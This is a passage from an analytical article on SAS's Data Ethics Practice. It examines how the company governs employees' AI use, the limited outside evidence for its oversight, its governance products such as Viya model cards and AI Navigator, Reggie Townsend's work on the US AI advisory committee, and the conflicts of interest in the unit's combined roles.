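The plays fit Townsend's view that companies should govern each use of AI and not just each model. The same model could draft an advertisement or sort job applications, and a mistake in sorting applications could keep someone from getting a job. Townsend did not list the steps in each play, but some steps probably repeat the generative AI policy. That policy requires employees to have a person review all generated content for accuracy and bias, protect confidential information, respect privacy and disclose the use of AI when people would otherwise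 be misled.

Recruitment will be a good test of the plays. SAS has not said whether its human resources play requires the company to follow the rules it sets for customers who use its software in employment decisions, though it would be reasonable to expect this.

### A request to use DeepSeek

Townsend told journalists at the 2025 conference that two employees had recently contacted him within two hours of each other. One wanted to use ChatGPT for account planning, and the other wanted to use DeepSeek for internal workflows. DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company that runs a chat service and releases models others can install on their own computers. ITPro reported the requests but not what SAS decided.

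One way to examine the DeepSeek request is to ask Townsend's three questions. On the podcast in 2026, he said that people who cannot answer them should probably slow down or stop until they can.

1. **For what purpose?** "Internal workflows" is too vague to judge. Summarising public news articles carries little risk, while summarising customer contracts could expose confidential information. The employee would need to name the task and the data.
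2. **To what end?** A month's trial by one person is different from connecting DeepSeek to company systems. SAS might also ask whether it saves more time than a tool the company has already approved.
3. **For whom might it fail?** The employee could receive a wrong answer, but customers and people named in the documents could suffer more from a leak. They would have no say in the decision and might never hear of it.

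The answers also depend on which version of DeepSeek the employee wanted. The chat service would send text to DeepSeek, while SAS could run a downloaded model on its own machines. A cautious reviewer might refuse the chat service but allow the downloaded model for harmless data.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An employee asked to use DeepSeek | Documented by Townsend's account |
| The generative AI policy covered the request | Documented as a general rule for business use |
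| SAS reviewed the tool | Inferred from its general procedure |
| Somebody asked the three questions | Inferred from Townsend's later advice |
| The oversight committee discussed the request | Possible, but no evidence |
| SAS approved, refused or changed the request | Unknown |

The ChatGPT request deserves the same scrutiny as the DeepSeek request, though DeepSeek's Chinese ownership may attract more attention. If risk depends on the use, as Townsend argues, the ChatGPT request could have been the more sensitive of the two, because an account plan is likely to contain customer information and an internal workflow may not.

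Townsend also said he had "zero desire" to know the details of every use of AI at SAS. That is sensible in a large company, but it means most decisions depend on the policy, the plays and the judgement of other managers. Requests also cover only the uses that employees choose to report.

### How much outsiders can check

In its public descriptions of the Quad and its approach to the AI Act, SAS does not report how many proposals it has refused, give audit results or state that the oversight committee can block a sale. The company probably has some of this information. SAS's *AI Governance*, a general guide for other organisations, recommends documenting decisions for auditors and escalating concerns. If SAS follows its own advice, it could count the proposals it changed or rejected without identifying anyone.

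In November 2024 SAS signed the EU's AI Pact, a voluntary pledge to start applying the AI Act's principles early, and a year later it published its *AI Pact Report* (2025). Signatories report on their own progress, so their reports are no substitute for an independent audit.

SAS says on its website that oversight "ensures" that AI technologies and processes follow the principles. In 2026, however, Townsend told CIO&Leader that it would be hard to find any organisation that had truly put responsible AI into operation, and that SAS was still doing so. His account is more believable, partly because he had little to gain by admitting that the work was unfinished. He was speaking more than four years after SAS adopted the principles, which suggests that they were easier to write than to apply. He added that companies often talk about responsible AI when they mean telling others what to do, without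 changing their own practices.

SAS's promises about generative AI are the best evidence that it has accepted limits on its own conduct. SAS says it does not train models on customers' prompts or the answers they receive, and that it will put its commitments in a contract. A customer cannot easily check whether SAS keeps such a promise, but could take legal action if it discovered a breach. People whose data the customer holds would not normally be parties to that contract, so they would have to rely on the customer or on privacy law.

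## The practice's work on products and public policy

SAS's customers run many of the models that affect the public, so the Data Ethics Practice can reach more people through SAS's software than through rules for SAS staff. Townsend's wider organisation also advises customers on governance, and he has advised the US government on AI policy.

### From the 2021 review to SAS Viya

The practice began its product work in 2021 by reviewing SAS's portfolio against the principles. Townsend said on The Health Pulse that the team was weaving a "data ethics story" through the portfolio. He probably meant both redesigning products and describing existing features in ethical terms, because he had said earlier in the episode that the practice would coordinate SAS's messages as well as its designs. SAS does not appear to have published the review's findings or a list of products it changed as a result.

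Data scientists and business development specialists from the practice work "hand in hand" with the people who build SAS's AI, according to SAS. Their work includes SAS Viya, the company's main data and AI platform, in which customers build, run and monitor models. Viya's features match the six principles roughly as follows:

| Viya feature | What it does for a bank's loan model | Principle it mainly serves |
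|---|---|---|
| Bias detection | Compares results across groups and flags data that could lead to unfair treatment | Inclusivity, and equity under human centricity |
| Explainability | Shows which facts about an applicant most affected the score | Transparency |
| Model cards | Summarise the model's accuracy, fairness and drift | Transparency |
| Decision auditability | Lets the bank record, approve and review its decision process | Accountability |
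| Model monitoring | Warns when the model's performance changes | Robustness |
| Data masking | Hides details that could identify applicants | Privacy and security |

It is hard to tell how many of these features exist because of the practice, since SAS sold tools for governing models long before 2021. SAS says the research firm Chartis had named it a leader in model risk management (controlling the harm that faulty models can do to a business) for 11 years in a row as of the firm's 2024 report.

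Members of the practice have promoted model cards. *Implementing Trustworthy AI Models by Generating Comprehensive Model Cards Using Model Managers* (Phukon, 2024) describes a webinar in which Sawant and Allie DeLonay, a fellow data scientist, answered customers' questions about the cards. On SAS's sales page *Develop AI responsibly, consistently and in a trustworthy way*, Townsend calls the company's cards the industry's "most robust." The idea came from Google engineers in 2018, as SAS's *A Nutrition Label for AI Models* (2024) acknowledges. SAS added the cards to Viya in July 2024, more than a year after BigDATAwire listed them among the platform's features.

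SAS compares the card to a nutrition label. According to SAS's *Creating a Model Nutrition Label* (2024), the card uses charts so that people without technical training can follow it, and most of it fills in automatically as a team develops a model. That makes the paperwork harder to skip. But the intended readers are people with access to the customer's Viya system, such as engineers, managers and risk staff. A refused loan applicant would not normally see the card unless the bank shared it.

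Townsend wants customers to govern every model in the same way, including those they build with free tools such as Python and R. "Just bring all the models to our repository," he told BigDATAwire. Risky models built elsewhere would then go through the same checks, but customers would also become more dependent on SAS.

Human centricity is the hardest principle to support with software. A bank can use Viya to compare a loan model's errors across groups, but not to determine whether the loans are good for the people who take them. Software also cannot diversify a design team, which is part of inclusivity, or compensate someone the bank wrongly turned down, which full accountability might require.

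SAS's free Trustworthy AI Life Cycle is meant to help teams apply these principles. Its questions cover eight phases of a project, from identifying stakeholders to reviewing the finished work, and SAS describes the result as an auditable document. A bank's team building a loan model, for example, would have to write down whom the model might affect before preparing any data. The team could still give careless answers, but a manager or auditor could see them later.

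### Advice and governance products

SAS launched AI Governance Advisory, a service for customers, in April 2024. It starts with a short meeting about what governance means for the customer's organisation, then offers access to other experts and advice on strategy and tools.

The AI Governance Map followed in May 2025. A customer fills in an online assessment of its oversight, compliance, operations and culture, the four parts of the Quad. The customer then receives a report that rates its progress, compares it with others in its industry and recommends next steps. For instance, a hospital that monitors its models well but has nobody with authority to stop a project should learn that its oversight is weak.

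The map depends on customers' own answers, so an organisation that overrates itself will probably get a flattering report. The map also brings in business, since SAS sells products for many of the weaknesses it might reveal. At the launch, Townsend said SAS could "fill in the gaps" in a customer's existing governance. SAS does not appear to have published its own results from the assessment, though they would help outsiders judge how well the Quad works.

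SAS also said in May 2025 that it would "soon" launch a single product for governing AI systems from any source. That product seems to be SAS AI Navigator, which SAS announced in April 2026 for release in the third quarter. It went on sale on 5 October, according to SAS (2026). Existing customers can try it free for six months, and it works without other SAS products, according to SAS's *Powering AI Governance* (2026).

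Navigator is mainly a register of an organisation's AI. It lists the models and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence) that the organisation has built or bought, along with the business purpose of each. A bank with a customer-service chatbot could record who owns the chatbot, which company's model it runs on and which policies apply. Navigator would then flag missing documents or possible policy breaches. Employees can also look up which AI tools their employer allows, which would have helped the SAS employee who wanted to use DeepSeek.

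Navigator customers can import "policy packs" of guidelines, assessment questions and risk categories from two SAS partners, Protiviti and Asenion (Bannier, 2026, *SAS tames AI chaos*). Erasmus MC, a large Dutch university hospital, tested the product early. SAS cautions that Navigator does not guarantee compliance with any law.

Like SAS's internal plays, Navigator starts from each use of AI. It mainly serves accountability, because a named owner can less easily blame somebody else. SAS advertises Navigator as a way to reduce "shadow AI", meaning tools that employees use without permission. However, its published feature list does not include a search for unregistered tools, so the register may be incomplete.

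Townsend's sales argument is that governance is "a growth driver" as well as a compliance measure. *SAS Launches AI Governance Tools to Tame Agentic AI in the Enterprise* (Robb, 2026) also quoted him as saying that it must be "convenient rather than a drag on the business". As Bannier noted, SAS's 2026 *Data and AI Impact Report* found that organisations were 15 times more likely to report a strong return on their AI spending if they had practices to make their AI trustworthy. This does not show that governance caused the returns, since companies that already make money from AI can afford more governance, and well-run companies may be better at both.

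### How outside analysts rate the products

The most detailed outside assessment is Chartis' *AI Governance Solutions, 2025* (2026), which named SAS a "category leader". Chartis gave SAS 4.5 for model management, 4.2 for workflow, 4.0 each for governance, data management and dashboards, and 3.9 for the range of models it covers. It called the first two scores "best-in-class" and the others "advanced". Chartis published the assessment in January 2026, months before SAS released Navigator.

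Chartis uses customer surveys and expert interviews as well as briefings from the companies it rates, so its view of the software is more credible than SAS's own. But it measures how complete a company's products are and how well they might sell, so a high score does not show whether SAS turns down harmful deals or follows its principles internally.

The products are also less unusual than SAS's publicity suggests. Donald Farmer, founder of TreeHive Strategy, told TechTarget that SAS was "doing real work" with its 2026 releases, but that they were similar to what other data companies offered.

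### Advising the US government

Townsend's most prominent policy role was on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the president. The Department of Commerce appointed him to a three-year term in April 2022. In BigDATAwire's *People to Watch 2023* (2023), he said he sat on two subcommittees, one on preparing the workforce for AI and the other on how government could use AI to benefit citizens.

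The committee had some influence under President Biden. Its first report, in May 2023, proposed a chief AI officer for federal agencies and wider use of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) voluntary guide to managing AI risks. Biden's executive order that October included both ideas, according to NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024). The report does not credit individual members, so Townsend's contribution is unknown.

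Townsend's influence is easier to see in the committee's work on AI literacy. NAIAC's *Enhancing AI Literacy for the United States of America* (November 2023) recommended a national campaign to teach people about AI. Townsend urged the same campaign in his written statement to the Senate forum that month, arguing that people need a basic understanding of AI, as they do of electricity. He may have brought the idea to the committee or taken it from his colleagues.

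The committee voted for a draft report to the incoming Trump administration on 28 January 2025, according to Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025). The committee still exists, but NIST's web page *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* (updated July 2026) lists no upcoming meetings and does not name the current members. Townsend's first term should have ended in 2025. His SAS author profile states that he "has advised" the White House as a member, which suggests but does not confirm that he has left.

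### Other outside bodies

Townsend also serves on the board of EqualAI, a nonprofit that works to reduce unconscious bias in AI. Its chief executive, Miriam Vogel, chaired the advisory committee while he served on it. SAS says it collaborates with EqualAI but gives few details of what it contributes.

In 2024, SAS joined more than 200 organisations in NIST's AI Safety Institute Consortium, which was meant to help develop standards for safe AI. In May 2026, NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and shifted its focus towards measurement, innovation and adoption. Existing members had to sign an amendment to stay, and SAS does not seem to have announced whether it signed. One of the consortium's six new task groups will write standard templates for documenting AI models. SAS has experience with this kind of documentation and sells a product for it.

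FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST has not published records of the consortium's meetings or accomplishments, so outsiders cannot easily tell what SAS did there.

SAS says it worked with the Veritas consortium, led by Singapore's central bank and financial regulator, to build the consortium's toolkit for responsible AI into SAS products for financial companies. A bank could therefore use checks that SAS had not designed alone, although SAS does not report how many banks use them. SAS was also an early member of the Coalition for Health AI, a group of hospitals, universities and technology companies that develops guidance on medical AI. Its contribution to the coalition is unclear.

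### When Townsend thinks governments should regulate

Townsend told Axios in March 2023 that regulators would never "outrun innovation" and questioned whether they should try. He would let innovation happen under "a watchful eye", then "harness it" to prevent undue harm once it began to reach a critical mass of people.

Lawmakers know little about a new technology's uses at first, so early rules may ban something useful or miss the real danger. But waiting is also risky, because a technology can do serious harm before it is common. A faulty model used in three hospitals may never reach a critical mass, but the patients there still need protection. Waiting also fits poorly with Townsend's own rule of starting with the most vulnerable, since they may be among the first people a new system hurts.

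His Senate statement eight months later gives less support for delay. In it he wrote that trustworthy AI begins "before the first line of code" and asked the government to aim for standards on bias detection, explainability, decision auditability and monitoring. The two positions are compatible if he meant that companies should take care from the start and governments should step in later. He may also have thought that by November 2023 AI had reached the point where government should act. He wanted most effort to go toward addressing existing risks in areas such as health care, public safety and banking, with some research into the extreme threats that worry many AI experts.

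### The conflict of interest

The same four capabilities appear, in the same order, in SAS's description of Viya from when it joined the NIST consortium. Townsend also recommended model cards to the Senate before SAS had released its own. He may simply have recommended what he believed in, and SAS may have built it for the same reason. Rivals could meet such standards too, and he also asked for things that would not obviously help SAS, such as public funding to make AI research cheaper for others to enter. Even so, the overlap shows why somebody might object to the unit's combination of jobs:

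1. Townsend's organisation helps judge whether SAS's own AI follows the six principles.
2. It also promotes SAS's governance products and runs a governance advisory service for customers.
3. Its leader advises governments on rules that could increase demand for those products.
4. People with a stake in sales may judge their employer's products leniently and prefer rules that suit them.
5. Outsiders should therefore not treat the organisation's approval of SAS's AI as independent.

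The first three premises are well documented. The fourth is a reasonable generalisation about people, although there is no public evidence that Townsend or his staff have approved something they should have stopped. The conclusion does not depend on such a case, because it is about how much to trust a judgement that outsiders cannot check.

The objection is weaker for the advisory committee than for SAS's internal decisions. Townsend's employer was publicly known, and the committee also included academics, a trade union official and the head of a research group that studies technology's effects on society. However, other members worked for IBM, DataRobot and Credo AI, all of which Chartis lists as sellers of AI governance products. These companies compete with SAS, but they would all benefit if more organisations had to document and monitor their AI.

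SAS's best reply is that the unit's commercial value protects its budget and gives engineers a reason to listen to it. Selling governance products may even make the team stricter, because a scandal over SAS's own AI would be more embarrassing when SAS sells AI governance to others.

This reply gives a reason the unit might have power, but does not show whether the unit uses it when ethics would cost SAS money. Records of the unit's advice could help settle this. The reply would look much stronger if the practice had delayed a profitable product or made SAS fix a governance tool that missed bias. It would look weaker if the staff who review products had sales targets, or if they objected less often to governance products than to others with similar risks. An outside audit could check for sales targets and compare how often staff object, without naming customers. SAS has not published such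 an audit or said how it sets these employees' pay.
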